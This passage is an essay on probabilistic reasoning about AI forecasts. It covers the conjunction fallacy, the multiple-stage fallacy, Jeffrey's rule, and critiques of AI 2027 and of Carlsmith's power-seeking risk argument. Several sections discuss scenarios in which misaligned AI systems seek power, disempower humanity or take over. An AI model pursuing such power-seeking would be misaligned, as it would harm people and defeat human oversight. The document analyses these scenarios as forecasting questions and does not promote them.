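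Hertwig's wording removed the effect in only one of the four experiments. The 2021 replication used the same set-up as that experiment with a much larger sample and found the effect with both wordings. So the ambiguity of "and" does not seem to explain the Linda result. The effect does not always appear, though. Both teams also described James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, and asked about artists and Republicans. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for him, and Mellers and colleagues found it in only some of their tests.

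None of these experiments repeated the question about Poland, but the objections might still apply to it. Professional forecasters who choose from a list of percentages are unlikely to think "probability" means "believability". They might have read "an invasion, and a suspension" to mean that either event would count, which would justify the higher number, though that would be an odd way to read a forecast. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also noted that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events. Anyone who takes that view has to reject all numerical forecasts about AI, since coding will be automated at most once.

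The size of the effect among readers of AI scenarios is unknown. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and said that the results don't show how common the errors are elsewhere. Charness, Karni and Levin reported in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that fewer people made the mistake when a small reward was at stake, and far fewer when they could discuss the problem with others, especially in groups of three. They doubted that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. But the effect seems most likely to matter when people read alone and never see the shorter claim beside the longer one, which is how most people read a scenario.

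People are less likely to rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone if they count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. Asking how many of 100 men were in each group cut this to 25%. Also asking how many were over 55 cut it to 11%. A reader of a scenario can do the same by imagining 1,000 futures and writing down how many contain the ending, how many contain the premise and how many contain both.

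### The most likely step at each point

A writer might try to avoid improbable stories by choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland's example of a 3% monthly chance of some extraordinary shock shows what goes wrong. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence in December 2027, a span of 33 months. If the months are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a shock is

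0.97³³ ≈ 0.37

so the chance of at least one shock is about 63%. A story that follows the most likely event each month contains none.

This story, with no shocks, is still the most likely single path, at 36.6%. A path with a single shock in, say, May 2026 has a probability of only about 1.1%. But there are 33 such paths, one for each month, and together they have a probability of 37.4%, slightly more than the path with no shocks. Paths with two or more shocks make up the rest. A writer who picks the most likely path is therefore probably wrong about whether anything extraordinary happens.

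To avoid this, the writer can decide which feature of the future matters, such as the number of shocks, and choose a likely value for it. If that value is one, the writer would put one shock somewhere in the story, perhaps in a month drawn at random. This makes the exact story much less probable, but more like the futures we should expect.

Dates have a similar problem, because the most likely date can be earlier than the median. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this distinction in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The modal story, which is more likely than any other particular story, has humans losing control at the end of 2027, but he put the median around 2030 or 2031. Forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold also peaked around the end of 2027, with a median in 2031.

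Harms explained the gap by the kinds of surprise that could occur. A hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, while a war over Taiwan, strict regulation or the arrest of an important chief executive could slow it down. The slowdowns can be much larger, because a step that should take six months can finish at most six months early but can be years late. Adding up the time each step should take therefore tends to give too early a date, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy.

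Adding up the most likely duration of each step in a project may give neither the median nor the most likely total. Suppose a project has three steps, and each independently has a 20% chance of taking 3 months, a 50% chance of taking 6 months and a 30% chance of taking 18 months. The most likely duration of each step is 6 months, which adds up to 18 months. But the project finishes that quickly only if no step takes 18 months, which has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%. The median total is 27 months, and the most likely total is 30 months, which happens when two steps take 6 months and the other takes 18.

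This example only partly describes how *AI 2027* got its date, because Kokotajlo chose the year by overall judgement rather than by adding up steps. A forecast of a single date can also have a mode earlier than its median, because some of the probability lies far in the future. Scott Alexander's estimates have this shape. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gave 2031 as the year of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his most likely scenario and 2034 as his median. He also recalled giving only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as in *AI 2027*.

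MIRI's Harms expected people to look back on the scenario and call it too fast, because some unlikely event would have slowed things down. If AI arrives later than 2027, that will be weaker evidence against the team than it may appear, because they already allowed for that in their median forecasts.

### Claims with dates

Forecasts often estimate separately when something will happen and how long its consequences will take, so we have to combine the two to estimate when the consequences will arrive. In the same post, Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gave a 25% chance that it would exist by 2027. He then estimated the diffusion gap, the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of all knowledge work jobs. He gave a 25% chance that this gap would be less than three years and a 50% chance that it would be less than ten.

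A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that if AGI arrived by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and proposed a bet at three to one. The bet uses the 25% estimate for the technology as if it were the probability of both the technology and its effects. Another commenter multiplied the two 25% estimates to get 6.25% for AI replacing half of knowledge work jobs by 2030. A third also got about 6%, but wasn't sure the odds multiply that way.

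If the date AGI arrives and the gap between its arrival and AI doing half of knowledge work are independent, the probability that AGI exists by the end of 2027 and the gap is less than three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or 1/16. In that case, AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. The same would be true if AGI arrived in the middle of 2028 and spread within two years, or arrived in late 2026 and took three and a half years to spread. The product leaves out these cases, so under independence the probability that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is at least 1/16.

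We can roughly estimate how much it leaves out by spreading Alexander's probabilities evenly over the periods he gave. His 25% for AGI by 2027 then covers the middle of 2026 to the end of 2027, and another 25% covers 2028 to 2034. Similarly, 25% of the probability for the gap lies between zero and three years, and another 25% between three and ten.

| AGI arrives | Diffusion gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
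| By the end of 2027 | Under three years | 6.25% |
| By the end of 2027 | Over three years, but short enough | 0.7% |
| 2028 to 2030 | Short enough | 1.3% |
| Total | | About 8% |

The even spread is an assumption, but any spread that gives the other combinations some probability will put the total above 1/16.

The date and the gap are probably not independent, because faster AI progress would both bring AGI sooner and shorten the gap. Alexander's main argument for a short gap is that AI could manage its own adoption by doing the work for which companies would otherwise need IT departments and consultants. Suppose AGI by 2027 would be a sign of fast progress, and so would raise the chance of a gap of under three years from 25% to 40%. The combination in the first row would then have a probability of 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, even before we add the other combinations. If early AGI always came with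 a short gap, the first row's probability would be 25%.

The connection may be weaker than that. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the chance of a gap longer than three years to regulation, and smarter AI may not shorten regulatory delays by much. Companies and governments would also have had less time to prepare for an early AGI. If that made short gaps less likely than usual, the probability could fall below 1/16. On balance, the shared effect of AI progress seems stronger, so somewhat above 8% is a better reading of Alexander's estimates than 1/16.

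The difficulty arises because he estimated the date and the gap separately. Elsewhere in the post, he gave estimates that we can multiply directly. He gave a 20% chance that the first AIs that humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gave a 30% chance that the future will still go permanently wrong in some other way, such as through a dictatorship. The second estimate assumes that the first danger is avoided, so the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

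Even his estimates for the date of AGI and the gap assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, according to a footnote. The 8% therefore depends on both assumptions too, and we have to multiply it by the chance that neither event happens in time. Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the US and China will agree on a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI. But much of that probability could fall after 2030, so reducing the 8% by two fifths would be too much.

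## When multiplying stages gives too low a number

The chain rule gives the right answer only if each probability in the product is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. If we list enough steps, give each a modest probability and ignore how they are connected, we can get a number close to zero for almost any event, even a fairly likely one. A prominent criticism of *AI 2027* used this kind of calculation.

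### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the AI 2027 team had told a vivid story without giving probabilities for its critical steps. For the story to come true, AI agents would have to become reliable, and researchers would have to invent the method the story's AIs use to reason in streams of numbers. It would also require governments to make particular choices, the machines to develop particular motives, and people to put up no resistance.

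Marcus supposed that there were eight such conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered very generous. He also assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent, and that the scenario happens only if all eight come true:

0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

This is about 4 in 100 billion. In the race ending, bioengineered human-like creatures have replaced us by 2035. Marcus concluded that the chance of this was indistinguishable from zero, and that an asteroid was far more likely to hit him.

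Much of the argument is right. The race ending requires many things besides superhuman coding. As Marcus pointed out, the timelines supplement argues at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027. Even if it did, the AIs would still have to acquire goals of their own, turn against people and win.

The problem is that multiplying the probabilities this way assumes the conditions are independent, so learning that one came true shouldn't change our estimates for the others. Under that assumption, even if seven of Marcus's eight unlikely conditions came true, we should still give the eighth only a 5% chance. By then, most people would suspect they had been wrong about AI in some general way and would think the eighth much more likely than before.

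If all we know is that each condition has a 5% chance on its own, the chance of all eight could be anything from zero to 5%. It would be 5% if they always came true together. To see how much depends on this, keep 5% for the first condition and suppose that each later one has a 70% chance given all those before it:

0.05 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.0041

The result is about 0.4%, roughly a hundred million times higher than Marcus's. He could still give each condition a 5% chance on its own. In 1,000 futures, for example, one condition could hold in 50, and the next could hold in 35 of those 50 and in 15 others, which also makes 50.

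The 70% is invented, and using 50% would give an answer of 0.04%. The dark ending remains unlikely with either number, and Marcus could argue for a lower one by showing that the later steps are hard even when the earlier ones have succeeded. But governments routinely plan for risks of 1 in 250, not 4 in 100 billion. Almost all of the difference between those two figures comes from an assumption he made to keep the arithmetic simple.

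Marcus also treated a delayed step and a step that never happens as the same kind of failure. He wrote that the timeline moves back if a longshot doesn't arrive on time, and that the scenario fails if any step doesn't happen. A late step makes the ending less likely to happen on schedule, but it may barely change the chance of the same ending five years later.

The first longshot Marcus doubted was that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Independent evidence is more mixed. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering,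 but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. By late 2026 agents were doing a good deal of the work of AI research, though it was less clear that they could do the research itself. Marcus was probably right to doubt the deadline, but the prediction partly came true within a year of it, so it was not much of a longshot.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy and divided it into three errors: people don't condition fully on the earlier stages, they forget that other routes may lead to the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 1. The blogger jefftk quoted and answered this list in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), because Yudkowsky had used one of jefftk's calculations as a bad example.

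Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 set out six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and Silver forecast 2%. By March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. Two more at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction market prices implied about 74%.

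A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Suppose that 1,000 candidates look just like Trump in August 2015. Of these, 200 have solid support and a 90% chance of surviving each stage, while the other 800 have weak support and a 40% chance. Nobody can tell the two groups apart at the start, so the chance of surviving any stage, considered alone, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. The table shows what happens over successive stages.

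| Stage | Solid candidates left | Weak candidates left | Chance of surviving it, given survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 320 | 50% |
| 2 | 162 | 128 | 58% |
| 3 | 146 | 51 | 68% |
| 4 | 131 | 20 | 77% |
| 5 | 118 | 8 | 83% |
| 6 | 106 | 3 | 87% |

About 110 of the 1,000 candidates win, so the correct forecast at the start is 11%, about seven times what we get by multiplying six 50% chances together. After four stages, 152 candidates are left, and 110 of them, or 72%, go on to win. The numbers are invented, and the 72% is so close to the markets' figure only by coincidence. But as long as some candidates are stronger than others, the chance of surviving the later stages has to rise.

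Silver did raise his forecast as Trump survived. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* puts it at about 5% in September 2015, and Morris (2016), writing in *Fortune*, puts it at only 12 or 13% in early January. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable a month later. Yudkowsky suspected that people update less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. To fill in the last column of the table in August, Silver would have had to imagine how a run of Trump victories would change his mind, and then base his estimate on that changed opinion.

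One surprising result doesn't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. But *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes Silver's own later view that 2 or 5% had been too low and that 10 or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

Neglecting other routes probably had little to do with Silver's mistake, because a candidate can't win the nomination while skipping the primaries. It matters more in the small forecast. Someone who thinks superintelligence requires automated coding first would give S a probability of 15% instead of 18.5%, because they would leave out the futures in which superintelligence arrives without K.

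The reluctance to use high probabilities causes the largest error when there are many stages. For a train journey to go as planned, the driver has to turn up, the signals have to work, the line has to be clear and so on. If there are ten such requirements, and each has a 98% chance of being met if the earlier ones are, the journey goes as planned 82% of the time. Someone who feels that nobody should be more than 80% sure of anything gets 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, since each one lowers the answer even if readers supply the probabilities themselves.

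### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith knew about these problems when he divided the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

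Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming all the previous ones were true. Several people later reviewed the argument, including Lifland, four years before the AXRP interview. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave their own estimates, which Carlsmith published.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
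|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 5% |
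| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | about 30% | 1% |

Carlsmith listed three ways his method could mislead. It is hard to fully update on the earlier premises when estimating a later one, and extra premises may lower the total because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if there were little incentive to build it. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the catastrophe he had in mind, and he said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

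As a check, he tried an argument with only three premises. He kept the 65% for the possibility of building the systems, and gave 35% to alignment being much harder and 20% to misaligned systems then causing a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. But he gave the agreement little weight, because he had tried to make his estimates consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

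The total is also very sensitive to the probability given to each premise. With pessimistic and optimistic values, Carlsmith got anything from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He could have doubled it without greatly changing his mind about any one premise. If we raise the first five premises to 75, 90, 45, 75 and 45%, the total becomes 9.7%. A forecaster who underestimates every conditional probability by 5 or 10 points, perhaps because they don't fully imagine the earlier premises being true, could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

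### What the reviewers objected to

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) gave the premises of the three-step version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even that was a bit low, partly because he thought he hadn't properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy, and partly because a catastrophe can happen even if not all three premises hold.

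Soares's estimate shows that multiplying stages doesn't always produce a low number. It also shows where he and Carlsmith disagree. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. A factor of 1.3 comes from when the systems become possible, 2.7 from how hard alignment is, and 4.75 from whether misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe. To resolve their disagreement, they should discuss whether people could stop such systems rather than dates, which account for little of the gap. Soares believed that an AI with enough understanding of biology and engineering could kill everyone at once.

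Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises are about whether some AI system will disempower humanity, rather than how humanity could reach a position where nobody will deploy such a system. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, such a position might be one in which the major companies have agreed to slow down, or in which safe AI systems can prevent anyone from deploying dangerous ones. Readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to picture one system, or a small group of them, and ask whether it would succeed. If they ask how humanity could reach a safe position instead, they can more easily see how many companies and governments would have to behave well for years. Lifland thought this could justify very high probabilities for some of the premises, even though those probabilities would feel overconfident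 to write down.

Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for such a safe position. But he didn't want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, since that would bring in misuse of AI by humans, risks unrelated to AI and much else. This seems a reasonable limit, and Lifland's point still holds, because the number of actors matters even if we only care about power-seeking AI. Lifland's six estimates multiply to 30%, and he put the chance of any AI-related catastrophe, including ones outside the six premises, at 35 to 40%.

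The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive, and more worried about alignment. Their doubts were about a later step in the argument: they gave only a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, while he gave 40%. Someone who saw only the totals, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, might think the superforecasters were more sceptical about AI in general.

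Their six figures multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. That doesn't mean they made a mistake, because the estimates for each premise and for the whole argument all came from a group. Suppose Anna gives both steps of an argument 10% and Ben gives both 90%. On average, they give each step 50%, and 50% times 50% is 25%. But Anna's answer for the whole argument is 1% and Ben's is 81%, which average 41%. If people who give some steps high probabilities also tend to give other steps high probabilities, the product of the averages is lower than the average of the products. The reviewers of Carlsmith's argument showed some of this pattern. Those who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that misaligned systems would manage to take over. We should therefore ask a group to estimate the conclusion as well as the steps.

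The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. That is more than twice their figure for the six premises, but it covers an extra 130 years, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from asking about fewer stages.

Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little in response. He wasn't persuaded by the superforecasters' written arguments, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already taken into account that thoughtful people often worry less about AI than he does.

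### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the probability of each of ten steps conditional on the earlier ones having succeeded. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges gave probabilities between about 10 and 45% for AGI by 2043.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
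| A way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| AI costs below $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A huge increase in the production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

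Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. They admitted that any framework with ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether theirs was fair. They believed they had not missed other routes, because the steps are general and don't specify an algorithm or design. The main exception was their assumption that the AI will run on conventional chips made in very expensive factories, and they argued for that assumption at length.

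They also pointed out that many of their conditional probabilities differ from the unconditional ones. They expected the world to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today on the way to transformative AGI. But they also expected more regulation and a greater danger of war, because a country that sees a rival about to gain an overwhelming economic and military advantage might attack. Conditioning fully on earlier success can therefore lower a later probability as well as raise it, which people overlook when they expect every later stage to become easier.

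Critics have nevertheless accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the multiple-stage fallacy. They ask why, if we already have algorithms for transformative AGI, there is only a 16% chance that the cost falls below $25 an hour, when even an expensive AGI could do research on better software and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve by a factor of at most about 100 within 15 years, because chips were approaching known physical limits. They did not expect AI to speed this up very much. The critics may be right that this is too pessimistic, but that is a disagreement about engineering, and calling the estimate a fallacy doesn't settle it.

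The low total doesn't depend on one odd estimate, so critics would need to show that several are too low. If we raise faster learning to 80%, low cost to 50% and chip production to 80%, and leave the rest unchanged, the product rises to 4.3%. It passes 10% only if we also assume that nothing derails progress, which gives 11.5%. To reach 10% with ten steps, we would need a geometric mean of about 79% per step, compared with 58% in the table.

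The definition also makes the number lower. To count as transformative, the AI must do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and must already be in use at scale. Someone could accept the 0.4% without changing their probability for K in the small forecast, since coding needs neither robots nor a huge increase in electricity production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected stunning progress in AI over the next twenty years.

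### In defence of stages

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. Byrnes agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had identified a real problem, but he thought the mistakes were treating optional stages as required and not conditioning properly. In his view, readers had learned the fallacy's name and stopped looking for the actual mistake.

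jefftk made a similar defence. Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later, and jefftk had multiplied the chances that nothing would go wrong at each step. He replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones, and had explained this in a footnote. He saw only one main route from freezing to revival, and the alternatives that people suggested seemed even less likely. Nor was he a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had chosen a threshold above which he would sign up.

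He did concede a fault in his original version. Its many categories of "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure. The probability of each may have seemed modest, but he would not have given 75% to unspecified problems if he had considered them all at once. A forecaster can catch this kind of error by combining a few steps into one and estimating the combined step directly, as Carlsmith did.

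jefftk argued that stages help against the planning fallacy by making us think about what has to happen. He also noted that businesses successfully use the method for conversion funnels, estimating how many visitors to a website click on a product, how many of those put it in the basket and how many of those pay. But businesses have an advantage over AI forecasters. They measure each rate among people who have completed the previous step, so the rates are automatically conditional. An AI forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and can't count how often the next one follows.

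Carlsmith gave another reason to keep the stages. If we compress an argument into one or two premises, or estimate the conclusion directly, we may fail to notice how many things the conclusion requires. People who judge a story as a whole tend to overestimate its probability, as in Tversky and Kahneman's question about Poland, while multiplying stages tends to give too low a number. A forecaster who uses both methods and gets 5% from one and 30% from the other knows that at least one of the estimates needs more thought.

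### Adding up routes

We can make the same mistakes in reverse, and get too high a number, by listing many routes to disaster and adding up their probabilities. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires all six conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with a model Soares put forward in 2022, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

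Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. Adding them gives 100%, which would make catastrophe certain. We can add probabilities only if no two routes can happen together. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all depend on the same cause and always happen together, the chance is 10%. The small forecast avoids the problem because its two routes to superintelligence, one with K and one without, can't both happen.

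People who are reluctant to give probabilities above 90% may be just as reluctant to give probabilities below 10%. If ten routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the total can't be more than 20%, however the routes are related. A motivated pessimist can raise the total by listing more routes, just as a motivated sceptic can lower the product by listing more stages. Pessimists seldom write out the addition, so it is harder to check. They are more likely to say that AI could go wrong in many ways and leave readers to feel that one of them must happen.

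The answer can also depend on which outcome's requirements are multiplied. If a catastrophe requires six things and each gets 80%, its probability is 26%. If a good outcome requires six things and each gets 80%, its probability is also 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of missing it. If a forecaster treats anything short of the good outcome as a catastrophe, the probabilities of the good outcome and the catastrophe should add up to 100%. Here they add up to 52%, so some of the 80% estimates are too low, or some of the things on the lists aren't required.

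### Whether splitting a question improves forecasts

There is little evidence on whether breaking a forecast into parts makes it more accurate. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the forecasting blogger niplav (2024), found that only a few studies had compared people who did this with a control group who judged the forecast as a whole. In one of these studies, Edmundson (1990) asked people to extend a series of figures into the future. Those who estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately did better than those who estimated the whole. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) studied series disturbed by several special events at once, and found that people were more accurate when they estimated the effect of each event separately.

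The review also reports a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that splitting a question can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar or harder to judge than the whole, or if people get tired of answering so many questions. The warning seems to apply to AI scenarios, because few people have experience judging what happens after four unprecedented events. The positive results are less relevant because, as niplav observed, separating a trend from a seasonal pattern is quite unlike multiplying the probabilities of steps that either happen or don't.

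niplav therefore ran a test closer to the problem, using GPT-4 in place of people. The test used 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been resolved after the end of April 2023, so that the model could not have learned the answers in training. In one version, niplav told GPT-4 to give a probability and nothing else. In the other, it had to list the factors that were necessary and sufficient for a "yes", estimate each on the supposition that the earlier ones had happened, and multiply.

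The forecasts made by multiplication did better, with an average log score of −0.206 against −0.439 for the direct forecasts. A log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero. If these are natural logarithms, the scores correspond to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 81% and 64%. niplav had been 75% confident that the direct forecasts would score better.

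The result is weaker than it looks, because only the version that multiplied let the model write out its reasoning before it answered. niplav guessed that multiplying does push probabilities too close to zero but that thinking more carefully more than makes up for it, and gave a 55% chance that simply asking the model to think step by step would do better still. A method that lowers probabilities will also score well on any set of questions to which the answer is usually no. Questions on forecasting sites typically ask about the next few months, where a forecaster has past cases to go by at every step.

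A test on people would not take long. niplav suggested that four forecasters could spend 20 minutes per question, choosing at random whether to split it into steps, and together make 70 forecasts in less than six hours.

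## How downstream claims should move when the premise moves

Suppose a forecaster gives K a 30% chance in January and, after a disappointing year for coding agents, only 15% in December. If their conditional probabilities are still right, the new probability of K determines the probability of every other claim. Reconsidering each claim from scratch would take a long time, and the new numbers might contradict each other.

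### Jeffrey's rule

The usual way to learn from evidence is to treat it as certain. A forecaster who learns that K is true sets aside every future in which K is false, and their probability for S becomes 50%. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a rule for people who become more or less confident of something without being sure of it. He later explained that we often can't put what we have learned into a sentence. Someone who spends a month with a new coding agent may become less confident in K without being able to name a fact that changed their mind.

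To derive the rule, we start from the sum that gave us Pr(S) = 0.185. That sum, the law of total probability, holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it also holds for the new ones:

new Pr(S) = new Pr(K) × new Pr(S given K) + new Pr(not K) × new Pr(S given not K)

This doesn't help yet, because we know only the new probability of K. Rigidity is the assumption that the two conditional probabilities are the same as before. If we put the old ones in, we get Jeffrey's rule:

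new Pr(S) = new Pr(K) × Pr(S given K) + new Pr(not K) × Pr(S given not K)

With the numbers of the small forecast:

new Pr(S) = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1175

Of the 1,000 futures, those with K now count for 150 instead of 300, and those without K count for 850 instead of 700. The proportion with superintelligence stays the same within each group.

A shortcut is to multiply the change in K's probability by S's difference from the negation test, which gives a change in S's probability of −0.15 × 0.45 = −0.0675. The table does the same for the other claims and adds another invented claim, that some government will require AI companies to report serious accidents by the end of 2030. That claim has a probability of 0.80 if K is true and 0.75 if K is false.

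| Claim | Difference | With Pr(K) = 0.30 | With Pr(K) = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.45 | 0.185 | 0.118 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| K, S and G all true | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Accident reports required | 0.05 | 0.765 | 0.758 |

The probability of the reporting law barely changes, since governments have plenty of reasons to pass one without automated coding. G (a government takes over an AI company) and the full story each drop three percentage points, which is half of the full story's probability but only about a quarter of G's. The full story drops by a larger share because it can't happen without K, whereas a government might take over an AI company for other reasons.

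The rule also works with more than two groups of futures, as long as the groups cover every possibility and don't overlap. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, used it in this form, though not under Jeffrey's name. The organisation's model simulates many possible futures, each with its own date for the automated coder and its own takeoff. The groups are the possible dates. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He adjusted the simulated takeoffs for things the model leaves out, then reweighted the simulations to match his own dates and used them to estimate when AI would match the top human experts. The reweighting changed how much each date counted but kept the mix of takeoffs within each date.

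### Moving the other claims too little or too much

A forecaster who lowers K to 15% may forget about S and leave it at 18.5%. That is consistent only if the conditional probabilities have changed too. If S still has a 5% chance without K, then

Pr(S given K) = (0.185 − 0.85 × 0.05) / 0.15 = 0.95

so the forecaster now thinks automated coding would make superintelligence almost certain. If they keep the 50% instead, the chance of superintelligence without K has to rise from 5% to about 13%. Either change could be reasonable, but it would need an argument, and someone who simply forgot to update S doesn't have one.

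The opposite mistake is to drop the whole forecast once its premise looks doubtful. Even if K were certainly false, S and G would each keep a 5% chance, and with K at 15% they are well above that. The conditional probabilities also stay the same. A ministry that planned for a takeover of an AI company because automated coding seemed near might reasonably spend less on the plan when the probability of K halves. But if it drops the plan, it will have nothing ready in the 15% of futures where coding is automated, and the chance of a takeover in those futures is still 25%.

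A milder form of this mistake is to halve every probability because K has halved. The probability of the full story should halve, but S should fall by only 36% of its value and G by 27%. All these errors also occur when K rises. If K goes from 30% to 45%, S should rise to about 25%, but a forecaster who multiplies it by one and a half gets nearly 28%.

### Late or false

K can be false because automated coding comes late or because it never comes. Marcus thought that if a step came late, the whole timeline of *AI 2027* would move back, and that if a step never came, the scenario would fail. We can see when each view is right by splitting the 700 futures without K into those where automated coding comes late and those where it never comes, and by adding a claim with a later deadline, that superintelligence exists by the end of 2040.

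| AI takes over all the coding | Futures | Superintelligence by 2030 | Superintelligence by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 (K) | 300 | 150 | 240 |
| 2029 to 2035 | 400 | 35 | 240 |
| Not by the end of 2035 | 300 | 0 | 15 |

Now suppose K falls to 15%. The lost 150 futures could go to the second row, if the news is of a delay, or to the third, if the news is that AI has hit a lasting obstacle. The probability of superintelligence by 2030 is then 12.3% after the delay and 11.0% after the obstacle, so the kind of news hardly matters. It matters much more for superintelligence by 2040, where the probability falls from 49.5% to 46.5% after the delay but to about 38% after the obstacle.

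Marcus is right about delays when the later steps have to wait for the delayed one and aren't otherwise tied to the calendar. China's theft of the model, for example, has to wait for OpenBrain's coder. Other parts of the story depend on fixed dates. If the Oversight Committee's decision slipped by two years, it would fall under the president who takes office in January 2029, who might choose differently. A delay can also lengthen the time between steps. If everything happened at three quarters of the scenario's speed, the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence would become twelve.

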